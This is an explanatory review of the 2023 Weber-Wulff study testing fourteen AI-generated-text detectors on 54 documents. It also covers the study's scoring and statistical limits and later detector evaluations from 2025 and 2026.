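# Weber-Wulff et al. (2023): a test of fourteen detectors of AI-generated text

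## AI-text detectors in 2023 and how the study tested them

An AI-text detector is a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a given text. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next; ChatGPT is the best-known example. Dozens of detectors came on the market after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *Testing of detection tools for AI-generated text*, Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues (2023) tested fourteen of them on 54 documents of known origin, found them "neither accurate nor reliable", and advised universities not to use them.

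Universities wanted detectors because the software they already had could not catch ChatGPT. For more than two decades teachers had used plagiarism checkers, which compare a submission with a collection of existing texts and report the overlaps. ChatGPT writes new sentences, so the checkers usually find little to match. In January 2023 Smithsonian Magazine quoted one user of such checkers who said its output "shows up as a zero". Some schools banned ChatGPT or blocked it on their networks, but a ban is hard to enforce without a way to spot violations. The reporters O'Brien and Gecker (2023) described weeks of worried discussion at schools and colleges that month.

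Vendors claimed high accuracy. Edward Tian, a Princeton student, put the detector GPTZero online on 2 January and claimed, according to Tech & Learning's *What is GPTZero?*, that it caught ChatGPT's writing more than 98 percent of the time. Turnitin (2023), the maker of a widely used plagiarism checker, announced in February that its new detector identified 97 percent of ChatGPT and GPT-3 writing in the company's laboratory and wrongly flagged fewer than one human text in a hundred. The launch notice in eSchool News' *Turnitin Turns On AI Writing Detection Capabilities for Educators and Institutions* (2023) promised 10,700 institutions "98 percent confidence" from 4 April. In answers to customers' questions, Turnitin (2023) explained that the program flags text only at 98 percent confidence, which is not a detection rate, and that this caution means missing up to 15 percent of AI writing.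 By May Turnitin was reporting that results in real-world use differed from those in its laboratory.

OpenAI claimed much less for its own detector. Its *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reported that the detector caught 26 percent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human text. The company withdrew the detector on 20 July 2023, citing low accuracy.

None of this slowed adoption. Campus Technology's *Turnitin AI Detection Rates* (2023) reported that Turnitin's detector had checked more than 65 million papers by July and that almost 98 percent of Turnitin's institutions had it enabled. The 98 percent figure is weaker evidence of demand than it looks, because Turnitin added the feature to existing licences and at launch gave customers no way to hide it.

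### How a detector reaches a verdict

Detectors rely on two main methods, and some combine them. The simpler method measures how predictable the wording is. The detector runs the text through a language model and records the probability the model gave each word based on the words before it. It then combines these probabilities into one number, called perplexity. For a text of N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N, perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N), so if the model typically gave each word a one-in-twenty chance, the perplexity is 20. Tian, in *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection*, gives the example of a sentence that begins "Hi there, I am an AI". A model would most likely continue with "assistant", which keeps perplexity low, whereas "potato" would raise it. Detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of machine writing. GPTZero added a second measure, burstiness, which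 is the variation in perplexity across the document. People tend to mix plain and odd sentences more than language models do.

DetectGPT, one of the fourteen tools in the study, uses the same probabilities in a cleverer way. According to *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (Gehring and Paaßen, 2025), the program makes small changes to a text and checks whether a language model assigns the original a higher probability than the altered copies. Text from a language model tends to be at a local peak of probability, so almost any change makes it less likely. Human text shows this pattern less.

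Both techniques need a model's internal probabilities, and ChatGPT's were not public. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a human-computer interaction conference, notes that a detector must then use a substitute model, which weakens the signal. The version of DetectGPT in the test had this limitation, since it checked whether a text came from GPT-2, a much older OpenAI model.

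The alternative is to train a classifier. A developer collects texts labelled as human or AI and trains a program to tell them apart, without specifying which features it should use. OpenAI trained its classifier on pairs of human and AI texts. Turnitin trained its classifier on academic writing and output from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. This classifier also learned differences in word probability, so the two methods overlap. Turnitin's program cuts a submission into overlapping segments of a few hundred words, scores each sentence between 0 and 1, and averages the scores into a percentage for the document. Trained classifiers fit the particular models they learned from and may do worse on others.

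Neither method produces the kind of evidence a plagiarism checker does. A plagiarism checker can put the matching source next to the student's paragraph for anyone to compare, but a detector's percentage has no source behind it. *AI writing detection now available in Turnitin*, a staff page at the Australian National University, warned that it could be unclear how Turnitin had arrived at a result. Turnitin's report does highlight suspect passages, but this only gives the program's verdict in more detail. Weber-Wulff and colleagues emphasize that plagiarism checkers also make mistakes, but a teacher can check their findings, whereas a student accused on the basis of a detector's result has no evidence to rebut.

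### The two kinds of error

Suppose a teacher has 100 essays, 80 by students and 20 by ChatGPT, and a detector labels 18 of them as AI-written. ChatGPT wrote 14 of those 18, and students wrote the other four.

The four human essays wrongly labelled "AI" are false positives, a rate of 4 out of 80, or 5 percent. The six ChatGPT essays labelled human are false negatives, a rate of 6 out of 20, or 30 percent. Accuracy is the share of all essays that the detector labels correctly, which is 90 percent here. Precision is the share of its "AI" labels that are correct, which is 14 out of 18, or 78 percent. Accuracy depends heavily on the mix of essays. A useless program that labelled every essay human would still be 80 percent accurate on this set.

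Most detectors return a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as AI-generated. If the teacher raises the threshold, the detector might flag only eleven essays, one of them written by a student. The false-positive rate drops to about 1 percent and precision rises to 91 percent, but the detector now misses half of the ChatGPT essays. Accuracy barely changes, at 89 percent. In MIT Technology Review's *AI-text detection tools are really easy to fool* (2023), Daphne Ippolito, a Google researcher who had no part in the study, said that a false positive can have "dire consequences" for a student's career, while a tool with too many false negatives serves no purpose.

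### The documents

The eight authors belong to a working group of the European Network for Academic Integrity (ENAI), an association that studies cheating and research ethics. They work at universities in Germany, Latvia, Sweden, Czechia, Mexico and the United Kingdom. Debora Weber-Wulff, a retired computer science professor at HTW Berlin, has long studied plagiarism, and the working group itself, as ENAI explains on its page, grew out of an earlier one that tested plagiarism software. They set out five questions:

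1. Can detectors reliably recognise human writing?
2. Can they reliably recognise ChatGPT's writing?
3. Does machine translation change how they judge human writing?
4. Does editing by hand or by a paraphrasing program change how they judge ChatGPT's writing?
5. How far do different detectors agree?

The eight authors and a Slovak colleague, Július Kravjar, each contributed one document to each of six classes, for a total of 54.

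| Class | Origin of the text | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| 01-Hum | A person, writing in English | about 10,000 |
| 02-MT | A person, writing in another language, with machine translation into English | about 10,000 |
| 03-AI | ChatGPT, unaltered | at least 2,000 |
| 04-AI | ChatGPT, unaltered, from a different prompt | at least 2,000 |
| 05-ManEd | ChatGPT, with later edits by hand | at least 2,000 |
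| 06-Para | ChatGPT, with later rewording by the program Quillbot | at least 2,000 |

The human texts were at undergraduate level, on subjects from civil engineering to literature. None had ever been online or sent as an email attachment. Text on the internet may be in a language model's training data, which may make it so predictable to the model that it looks AI-generated. Using new writing also made it clear who wrote each text, which is uncertain for text copied from a website.

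For 02-MT, the writers worked in Bosnian, Czech, German, Latvian, Slovak, Spanish or Swedish. Google Translate produced six of the English versions and DeepL three. The study counts all nine as human, so flagging one as AI-generated is a false positive. This is debatable, because a person supplied the ideas and structure but a program chose the English words, and detectors measure wording. Turnitin's definition of a false positive covers only "fully human-written" text. The class makes most sense as a test of what happens to an honest student who translates their own work with such a tool.

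All the AI texts came from the ChatGPT version of 13 February 2023. The edits in 05-ManEd imitate those of a student in a hurry, with synonyms swapped in and parts of sentences moved around. The amount of editing varied by writer, from a few changed words to heavy reworking. Quillbot ran on its default settings. No class contains essays that a student and a chatbot draft together over several rounds, which Weber-Wulff et al. thought might be more typical of real use.

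### The tools and the scoring

Weber-Wulff et al. found eighteen tools by searching Google and social media. They dropped two that were unavailable, two that worked only as browser extensions, one that required payment and one that gave no measurable result. The twelve remaining free tools were Check For AI, Compilatio, Content at Scale, Crossplag, DetectGPT, Go Winston, GPTZero, GPT-2 Output Detector Demo, OpenAI Text Classifier, Writeful GPT Detector, Writer and ZeroGPT (a different product from GPTZero). Turnitin then approached the researchers and offered a login. They did not want Turnitin to be the only commercial system in the test, so they also invited PlagiarismCheck.

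The researchers tested the free tools from 7 to 28 March 2023, Turnitin from 14 to 20 April and PlagiarismCheck from 2 to 8 May. They ran 54 documents through each of the fourteen tools, for a total of 756 tests. The preprint, *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (2023), adds that the testers ignored requests to rate the answers because they did not want to give the tools extra training data. It also records two accidental repeats that gave different results. In one, Check For AI reported a low risk of AI and then, five days later, a high risk for the same document. The researchers did not systematically repeat tests, so each of the 756 results is essentially a single reading from a tool whose consistency is unknown.

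Few tools gave a plain yes or no, so Weber-Wulff et al. sorted every result into five steps, based on how likely the tool rated the text to be human-written. For the four tools that answered only in words, the researchers matched each phrase to a step. The table includes two of these four.

| Stated chance of a human writer | Label if a human wrote it | Label if AI wrote it | Check For AI's phrase | GPTZero's phrase |
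|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 80% | true negative | false negative | very low risk | likely entirely human |
| above 60%, up to 80% | partially true negative | partially false negative | low risk | none |
| above 40%, up to 60% | unclear | unclear | medium risk | none |
| above 20%, up to 40% | partially false positive | partially true positive | high risk | may include parts by AI |
| 20% or less | false positive | true positive | very high risk | likely entirely AI |

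GPTZero gave its verdicts in only three phrases, and how the study matched them to its scoring categories affects the tool's results considerably. The middle verdict, that a text might include parts written by AI, counts as a partial false accusation when a person wrote the text and as a partial success when ChatGPT did. A tool with an "unclear" option could avoid both outcomes.

From these labels, Weber-Wulff et al. calculated accuracy in four ways. The strictest counts only fully correct verdicts. The second also counts partially correct verdicts as correct, and the third gives them half a point. The fourth awards 16, 8, 4, 2 or 1 points, from fully right to fully wrong, so a tool that was wrong about everything would still score 6 percent. The error rates count full and partial errors together, on the assumption that a typical teacher would also act on a partial accusation. An "unclear"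 verdict earns no credit in the first three accuracy measures but does not count as an error in the error rates. Because 36 of the 54 documents started out in ChatGPT, overall accuracy mostly reflects how well a tool catches AI text.

### Unequal conditions and declared interests

Some of the fourteen tools limited the length of a text, so the testers cut whole sentences from the end of a document until it fitted. Writer accepted at most 1,500 characters, Compilatio 2,000 and GPTZero 5,000. The human texts, at around 10,000 characters, lost the most, and Writer received only about 15 percent of each. Turnitin and PlagiarismCheck had no such limit and processed every document in full. By Turnitin's own account this is an advantage, because its program has no overlapping segments to compare in a text of a few hundred words and tends to give an all-or-nothing verdict. Both companies also knew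 that the documents were part of a test, and the authors caution that these two tools' results may not be comparable with those of the free tools.

Two of the authors, Sonja Bjelobaba and Tomáš Foltýnek, helped to organise a 2023 conference that Turnitin sponsored. The preprint names only Turnitin as a sponsor, while the journal version adds Compilatio. Both companies had tools in the test. The authors state that the sponsorship did not influence the research. They had no funding beyond their own universities, and Uppsala University paid for open access. Three of them sit on the editorial board of the journal that published the study, the *International Journal for Educational Integrity*, so they could not review the paper. The two sponsors' tools ranked first and second, but the paper recommends none of the fourteen. The authors have posted the test documents and raw results so that others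 can check the scoring.

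## What the study found and how much its numbers can show

Turnitin's detector came first, with fully correct verdicts on 41 of the 54 documents, followed by Compilatio with 40 and the GPT-2 Output Detector with 39. Content at Scale came last with 18, which it got right because it never labelled any document AI-written. Across all 756 tests, 57 percent of the verdicts were fully correct.

The table ranks the tools by that strict count. Its 18 human texts include the nine that a program translated into English.

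| Tool | Fully correct | Fully or partly correct | Human texts flagged (of 18) | AI texts not caught (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turnitin | 76% | 81% | 0 | 10 |
| Compilatio | 74% | 80% | 0 | 11 |
| GPT-2 Output Detector | 72% | 74% | 2 | 12 |
| Crossplag | 69% | 70% | 3 | 13 |
| Go Winston | 67% | 74% | 0 | 12 |
| Check For AI | 59% | 74% | 1 | 12 |
| ZeroGPT | 59% | 74% | 0 | 13 |
| GPTZero | 54% | 78% | 9 | 3 |
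| OpenAI Text Classifier | 54% | 70% | 0 | 16 |
| Writer | 50% | 61% | 1 | 19 |
| DetectGPT | 46% | 74% | 0 | 13 |
| Writeful | 43% | 65% | 1 | 18 |
| PlagiarismCheck | 39% | 63% | 0 | 19 |
| Content at Scale | 33% | 33% | 0 | 36 |

The test texts came from GPT-3.5, according to Weber-Wulff's lecture slides *Mensch oder Maschine?* (2024). The GPT-2 Output Detector's third place is odd, because its developers trained it to detect text from a much older model. PlagiarismCheck came thirteenth, even though it shared Turnitin's advantages over the free tools.

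### Partly correct verdicts and the ranking

Turnitin's verdicts show how the four ways of calculating accuracy differ. They were fully right for 41 documents, partly right for three, unclear for three, partly wrong for three and fully wrong for four.

- Counting only fully correct verdicts gives 41 out of 54, or 76 percent.
- Counting partly correct verdicts in full gives 44 out of 54, or 81 percent.
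- Giving them half a point each gives 42.5 out of 54, or 79 percent.
- The points scale gives 41×16 + 3×8 + 3×4 + 3×2 + 4×1 = 702 out of a possible 864, or 81 percent.

Weber-Wulff and colleagues write in their discussion that every tool scored below 80 percent. That is true under two of their four scoring methods, the strict count and the half-point count, and of Turnitin's average over all four (79 percent), but Turnitin scored above 80 percent under the other two methods.

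Weber-Wulff et al. also write that the choice of scoring method has almost no influence on the ranking. This was a fair description of the preprint, which used three methods. The journal version added a method that counts partly correct verdicts as fully correct. Under that method, GPTZero rises from eighth place to third and DetectGPT from eleventh to joint fourth, while Crossplag falls from fourth to joint ninth. GPTZero gave 13 partly correct verdicts and DetectGPT 15, whereas Crossplag gave one. The added method therefore favours tools that hedge, and whether hedged verdicts deserve full credit depends on what a teacher would do with them.

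### Results by kind of text

The differences between kinds of text are much larger than those between the leading tools.

| Kind of text | Fully correct verdicts | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 94% | 2.4% flagged as AI |
| Human, machine-translated | 69% | 11.1% flagged as AI |
| ChatGPT, unaltered, first set | 63% | 19.8% missed |
| ChatGPT, unaltered, second set | 70% | 21.4% missed |
| ChatGPT, edited by hand | 30% | 51.6% missed |
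| ChatGPT, reworded by Quillbot | 15% | 71.4% missed |

The 2.4 percent amounts to three false positives in 126 tests, in which fourteen tools each checked nine ordinary human texts. Plagiarism Today's *Additional Challenges to Detecting AI Writing* (2023) pointed out that all three came from GPTZero. Translation raised the number of false positives to 14. GPTZero produced six of these, Crossplag three, the GPT-2 Output Detector two, and Check For AI, Writeful and Writer one each.

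For translated texts, the fall in accuracy from 94 to 69 percent overstates the danger to students. Of the 39 verdicts that were not fully correct, 19 were partly correct, meaning that the tool still classed the text as human-written but with less confidence. Check For AI, the clearest example, rated all nine ordinary human texts "very low risk" and seven of the nine translations "low risk". It had no fully correct verdicts on the translations but made only one false accusation. Weber-Wulff and colleagues infer that machine translation leaves some traces of AI in a text. Plagiarism Today questioned whether flagging such a text is a false accusation at all, since many teachers might not permit students to write a paper that way.

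Most of the tools did poorly on AI-generated text that had been lightly disguised. Apart from GPTZero, no detector caught more than six of the nine hand-edited texts or four of the nine that Quillbot had reworded, even counting partly correct verdicts. The amount of hand-editing varied widely, so the 51.6 percent figure for hand-edited texts is an average over quite different cases. The researchers assume that quick hand-editing is the most common form of misconduct, but the study has no data on what students do.

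Press coverage gives different numbers from these results. MIT Technology Review reported 96 percent accuracy on human text, 74 percent on ChatGPT text and 42 percent on slightly altered text. Those figures appear in the study, which describes them as averages over all its counting methods. But the 42 percent figure, which covers only the hand-edited class, matches an average of just the half-point and points methods. The strict count gives 30 percent for that class.

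The study's discussion also understates how often altered AI texts evaded detection. It gives the share that would pass as human as about 50 percent, but that figure fits only the hand-edited texts. The average across both classes of altered text is 61.5 percent.

A different problem affects all the figures for missed texts. The paper's formula defines a miss as an AI text that the tool rated as human or probably human, but the table of misses also includes "unclear" verdicts. A comparison with the paper's table of verdicts shows that these account for 55 of the 207 misses. Without them, the overall miss rate falls from 41 to 30 percent, ZeroGPT's from 36 to 8 percent, and Content at Scale's from 100 to 69 percent.

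The broader count is defensible because a teacher who reads "unclear" would probably take no action, the same as after a "human" verdict. But the paper's statement that the tools would attribute these texts to humans is wrong for the ones rated "unclear".

### GPTZero's middle verdict

GPTZero missed the fewest AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged the most human ones, both largely because of its verdict that a text "may include parts written by AI". It flagged nine of the 18 human texts, three ordinary and six translated, all with that verdict. It called 20 texts entirely AI-written, all correctly.

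GPTZero's middle verdict did little to separate human texts from altered AI texts. It went to nine of the 18 human texts and ten of the 18 altered ones, which is no real difference on samples this small. Under the scoring, GPTZero still caught 16 of the 18 altered texts, far more than any other tool, but ten of those 16 were middle verdicts.

GPTZero flagged nine of the 18 human texts as AI-generated, a false-positive rate of 50 percent. It also flagged 33 AI texts, so nine of its 42 positive verdicts, or 21 percent, were wrong. This agrees with the paper's own precision figure of 79 percent. Weber-Wulff and colleagues mistake the false-positive rate for this share when they conclude that half of GPTZero's positive verdicts would be false accusations and that the tool is therefore unsuitable for universities.

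The correction does not help GPTZero much. Two thirds of the test documents were AI texts, which gave detectors many chances to flag a text correctly. Consider a university that checks 1,000 essays, of which ChatGPT wrote 100 and students wrote 900. At the rates in the test, GPTZero would flag about 92 of the ChatGPT essays and 450 of the student essays, so 83 percent of its flags would be wrong.

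### What 54 documents can prove

Turnitin's 76 percent accuracy also depends on the mix of documents. The detector was fully right on 35 of the 36 documents in the four classes of unaltered text, but right on only six of the 18 altered AI texts. The researchers chose to make a third of the documents altered AI text. At the same rates, Turnitin would have scored 97 percent with no altered texts and 65 percent with half the documents altered. Nobody knew the proportion of altered AI text at a real university in 2023, so the 76 percent cannot serve as an estimate of how Turnitin would perform in use.

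The test does not contradict Turnitin's claim of 97 percent detection and under 1 percent false positives. Turnitin's detector recognised 17 of the 18 unaltered ChatGPT texts with full confidence and the other with less confidence, and it flagged none of the 18 human texts. The claimed false positive rate could still be badly wrong, because 18 human texts are far too few to check it.

Eight of the fourteen tools produced no false positives on the 18 human texts, but that result is compatible with any true false positive rate from zero to about 18.5 percent. A detector that wrongly flags 18.5 percent of human texts has about a 2.5 percent chance of clearing 18 in a row (0.815 to the 18th power), and 2.5 percent is the usual cut-off for the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval. If only the nine untranslated texts count, the upper limit rises to about 34 percent. To show a rate below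 1 percent by the same standard, a detector would have to clear roughly 370 human texts without a mistake.

The same 1,000 essays, 100 of them by ChatGPT, show what this uncertainty means for students. Turnitin caught 26 of the 36 AI texts in the test, or 72 percent. At that rate, a detector would catch 72 of the 100 ChatGPT essays.

| True false-positive rate | AI essays flagged | Honest essays flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
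|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72 | 0 | 0% |
| 1% | 72 | 9 | 11% |
| 18.5% | 72 | about 167 | about 70% |

All three rows are consistent with the test result, and the study cannot show which one is true. A teacher would treat a flag quite differently under the first row than under the last. The paper reports a precision of 100 percent for Turnitin, which is correct for these 54 documents but applies at a university only if the first row is true.

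The ranking is fragile for the same reason. First and second place are one document apart, as are second and third. One of Compilatio's results was "NaN% reliability" (NaN means "not a number") beside a picture of a robot's head, and the researchers counted it as a correct identification because of the picture. Plagiarism Today judged the sample too small for conclusions about any particular checker and thought it better suited to comparing kinds of text. That seems right, because detection fell after rewording in almost every tool that could detect anything, and the fall is far too large for one or two unusual documents to explain.

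Even the comparison between kinds of text rests on less evidence than it seems to. The average for each kind covers 126 verdicts on only nine documents, so one oddly written essay could produce wrong verdicts from several tools at once.

The researchers made the two sets of unaltered ChatGPT texts in the same way and expected the same scores on both, so comparing the sets helps show how consistent the results are. DetectGPT was fully right on two of nine texts in the first set and eight of nine in the second. OpenAI's classifier was fully right on two in the first and seven in the second. The researchers rechecked their records and uploaded some documents again. They got different values, which they attribute to inconsistency in the tools.

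Much of DetectGPT's gap between the two sets comes from how it worded its verdicts. It flagged all nine texts in the first set and eight in the second, but mostly as "likely" machine-written in the first and "very likely" in the second. OpenAI's classifier caught five texts in one set and eight in the other, even counting partly correct verdicts. Other tools also varied when tests were repeated. Besides the reversal by Check For AI, Weber-Wulff and colleagues mention in the preprint a document that ZeroGPT called AI-generated both times, but with different percentages. These incidents are reason enough to distrust a single result.

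The study's fifth question was how far the tools agree with one another. In the slides, Weber-Wulff answers "gar nicht" (not at all). The paper contains no measure of agreement that would support this, and the answer is wrong for ordinary human writing, where ten of the fourteen tools gave all nine texts the most confident human rating. The tools disagreed mainly about ChatGPT's writing. Four were fully right on every text in the first unaltered set, while Content at Scale recognised none. When asking whether detectors can recognise human writing, Weber-Wulff answers "na ja", roughly "so-so". This is harsher than the 94 percent result suggests, but easier to defend because nine texts can establish so little.

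### Stated limits and the vendors' replies

Weber-Wulff and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They tested only English text. Some documents contained computer code, but they did not examine separately how the tools handled it. They also left out essays that a student and a chatbot draft together, and they argue that the tools' poor results elsewhere give no reason to expect better ones on these essays. This is reasonable, but the error rate on such essays remains unmeasured.

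Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told MIT Technology Review in July 2023 that the study should have included text from AI tools other than ChatGPT. Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland gave a milder assessment of the detectors than the study's. He said that many were not highly accurate but that "they are not all a complete disaster either", and that Turnitin detected some AI-generated text with few false positives. The 18 human texts are only weak evidence for his point about false positives, for the reasons above.

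The vendors who replied to the magazine did not dispute the numbers. Compilatio said that its software only points out suspect passages and that schools must investigate further, for example by questioning the student orally. Annie Chechitelli, Turnitin's chief product officer, said that its detector alerts teachers to AI writing and does not determine whether misconduct took place. OpenAI referred the magazine to its warning that such tools are "far from foolproof", and GPTZero did not immediately respond. On its website, Turnitin quoted the study's verdict, "neither accurate nor reliable", and added that its detector had scored higher than the others.

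The replies from Compilatio and Turnitin address misuse of the detectors more than their inaccuracy. A teacher who follows the companies' advice and talks to the student first may avoid punishing an innocent person, but the detector's result still determines which students have to explain themselves. The advice also doesn't help teachers catch reworded ChatGPT essays, most of which the detectors don't flag.

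## Later tests of detectors, 2025 and 2026

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, dismissed independent studies of detectors as out of date and the techniques behind the tools as antiquated, citing Weber-Wulff et al. (2023) as the example. The older studies are out of date for unaltered text, on which the best detectors now make far fewer errors. But "antiquated" is too broad, because Turnitin already used a trained classifier in 2023, and so does Pangram, the commercial detector that did best in Jabarian and Imas's test. Their results also cover only two of the fourteen tools from 2023, and Turnitin is not among them.

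### Unaltered text

Jabarian and Imas, of the University of Chicago, collected 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020. About half were excerpts from novels, and the rest were news articles, blog posts, résumés and reviews. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote a counterpart to every passage. The researchers then ran the human and AI passages through Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and an open classifier built on the language model RoBERTa.

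They set the thresholds in two ways. For the tuned results, they picked the threshold that best separated human from AI passages of each kind in the test itself, which a teacher cannot do without already knowing who wrote each passage. For the other results, they used a fixed score of 0.5, which is closer to ordinary use. The ranges in the table run from the best to the worst kind of passage or model.

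| Detector | Human text flagged, tuned | AI text missed, tuned | Human text flagged at 0.5 | AI text missed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0–0.8% | 0–2% | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0–7% | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0–2.2% | 0–4.5% | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 31–78% | 0.5–51% | 95% | 0.5–1.8% |

Pangram and GPTZero do well whether or not their thresholds are tuned, but Originality.ai's results depend heavily on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed 37 percent of the passages by Claude Opus 4, and its tuned threshold for novels was as low as 0.003.

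A university might first set the highest false-positive rate it can tolerate, which Jabarian and Imas call a policy cap, and then see how much AI text a detector still catches. With a cap of 0.5 percent, Pangram missed less than 0.5 percent of the AI passages from any model, and Originality.ai missed between 1 and 23 percent. GPTZero could meet that cap only by flagging nothing, apparently because it gave about 0.7 percent of the human passages the same top score as most of the AI ones. With a cap of 1 percent, it missed 3 percent or less of the AI passages.

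The RoBERTa classifier is OpenAI's detector for GPT-2 output, so it is almost certainly the tool that came third in 2023. It flagged two of 18 human texts then, but here it flagged 95 percent of human passages at the fixed threshold. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, report a similar 93 percent for it on academic manuscripts from before ChatGPT. The gap from 2023 is too large to be chance, so the cause must lie in the texts, the version of the program or the way the testers read its score.

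In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested the same three commercial detectors against newer models. The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 published authors, split evenly among blogs, fiction and scientific writing. All dated from before 2022. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the AI texts. They produced 297 passages from only a short prompt, such as a request for a story about a lost dog. Pangram missed none of these, GPTZero missed two and Originality.ai missed one. Pangram and GPTZero flagged no human passages. Originality.ai flagged 19, and 16 of those were fiction.

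This is a real improvement for GPTZero. In 2023, all its false positives came from its hedged middle verdict. The current equivalent is "Mixed", and GPTZero gave that verdict to none of the human-written passages in Epoch AI's test.

The larger sample also gives a much better estimate of the risk to students. After 18 clean results in the 2023 test, a false-positive rate as high as 18.5 percent was still possible. By the same standard, 495 clean results rule out a rate above about 0.7 percent. Among 900 honest essays, that would mean at most about seven wrong flags, compared with 167 at the 2023 limit. The 0.7 percent limit is somewhat too low, because each author supplied five passages and a detector may treat passages by the same person alike. Counting the 99 authors as the sample raises the limit to 3.7 percent.

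The detectors did worse when the models imitated an author's style. Epoch AI showed each model five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram missed 10 percent of these pieces, GPTZero 11 percent and Originality.ai 18 percent. Scientific writing was the hardest to detect. The detectors missed 24 to 29 percent of it, and Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific pieces by Gemini. Epoch AI counted "Mixed" verdicts as misses. Counting them as detections would lower the overall figures to 6 percent for Pangram and 9 percent for GPTZero.

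Neither test used student writing. The closest evidence comes from *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, for which Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran GPTZero on the five essays in each of 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. GPTZero flagged virtually none of the thousands of essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT came into use. The main analysis counts only high-confidence "AI written" verdicts, which keeps false positives down.

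In the 2025 cycle, 56 percent of applicants had at least one flagged essay, although the programme banned AI. If that rate is close to typical, the earlier example's figure of 100 AI essays in 1,000 is too low, and a larger share of a detector's flags would be correct.

Detectors that do well on passages of several hundred words may not do well on everything students submit. *Trusting AI to detect AI* found that detectors performed acceptably on long theses but failed systematically on short coursework and engineering code. It also found a bias against technical subjects, which it attributes to the formulaic writing in those subjects.

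### Polished and mixed text

In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested human writing that AI had edited, whereas the altered texts in the 2023 test were all first written by ChatGPT. They took 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve the prose, and scored both versions with Pangram and GPTZero.

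| Abstracts | Detector | Originals flagged | Polished versions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 306 from 2013–2015 | Pangram | 0% | 64% |
| 306 from 2013–2015 | GPTZero | 0% | 38% |
| 336 from 2023–2025 | Pangram | 15% | 80% |
| 336 from 2023–2025 | GPTZero | 9% | 49% |

How good Pangram's 64 percent result is depends on a university's rules. If the university bans AI help, every polished abstract breaks the rules, and Pangram caught 64 percent of the violations. If students may polish their own drafts with AI, none of the polished abstracts break the rules, and 64 percent is the false-positive rate. Pangram detects traces of a model in the wording, which cannot show whose ideas the text contains.

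Karr and colleagues describe these flags as a penalty on honest editing, but that claim goes beyond what they tested. They asked Gemini to rewrite the prose and make it sound more human, without limiting the changes to grammar. A university that permits proofreading might well forbid such rewriting. Their results do show that a teacher who sees only a flag cannot tell whether Gemini polished an abstract or wrote it. Pangram also flagged 97 percent of the abstracts that Gemini wrote from the article alone, and GPTZero flagged about 85 percent.

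The flags on the recent originals are harder to interpret because nobody knows which of those abstracts had AI help. Pangram flagged 2 percent of them in chemistry and 27 percent in theology. Karr and colleagues found that long words and academic vocabulary were associated with higher scores, which suggests a bias against some fields. However, neither detector flagged any theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, so undisclosed AI use seems more likely to be the main cause, although writing styles may also have changed.

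The 2023 study left out texts that combine a student's writing with a chatbot's. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) reports a test that included such texts. Lucky Atamhenwan of Central Queensland University, who also founded an AI company, ran 81 essays through Turnitin, ranging from wholly human to wholly AI-written. Turnitin flagged none of the wholly human essays.

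Turnitin's percentages were much less reliable. They were often too high when AI had written 15 to 40 percent of an essay, and consistently too low when it had written 70 to 100 percent. Josh Johnston, Turnitin's vice-president of AI, replied that the scores did rise with the amount of AI text, and that a small set of artificially mixed documents may not resemble real submissions. Both points are fair, but a university that allowed AI to write up to a certain share of an essay could not enforce the limit with a score this inexact.

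Programs that reword AI text still defeat some detectors, and Jabarian and Imas and Karr and colleagues report very different figures for how often.

### New model versions

Vendors keep releasing models that existing detectors were not trained on. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) measured how this affects detection in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, dating from June 2023 to August 2026, rewrite 4,000 abstracts that the journal PNAS had published between 2009 and 2018. Each model condensed an abstract into bullet points, then expanded these into a new abstract. The researchers trained their own detectors on the results and set each detector's threshold to flag 1 percent of human abstracts.

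Detectors trained on the version they were checking caught a median of 99.9 percent of the rewrites. But text from a new model often arrives before a developer can collect examples of it. To imitate this, Nakajima and Mizuno trained detectors only on a vendor's earlier versions. These detectors still caught at least 85 percent of the rewrites for 18 of the 20 versions that had a predecessor. The exceptions were GPT-5, at 26.6 percent, and Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model of August 2026, at 3.8 percent.

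A detector can therefore work well through several model releases and then fail on the next one. Training only on the latest models does not solve this problem, because detectors trained on any of the three GPT-5.6 versions caught at most 0.2 percent of GPT-4's rewrites.

These failures coincide with changes in vocabulary. Nakajima and Mizuno counted how often each model used each word and compared the models in pairs with a measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the word frequencies of two models and M is their average, (P + Q)/2, the divergence is

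½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M),

summed over all words. It is 0 when both models use every word equally often and 1 when they have no words in common. Across 253 pairs of versions, a larger divergence went with worse detection from one version to the other (a rank correlation of −0.85). GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer were the two versions furthest from their nearest predecessors. The correlation does not prove that vocabulary causes the failures, but it could serve as a cheap warning, since checking it takes only a sample of the new model's writing.

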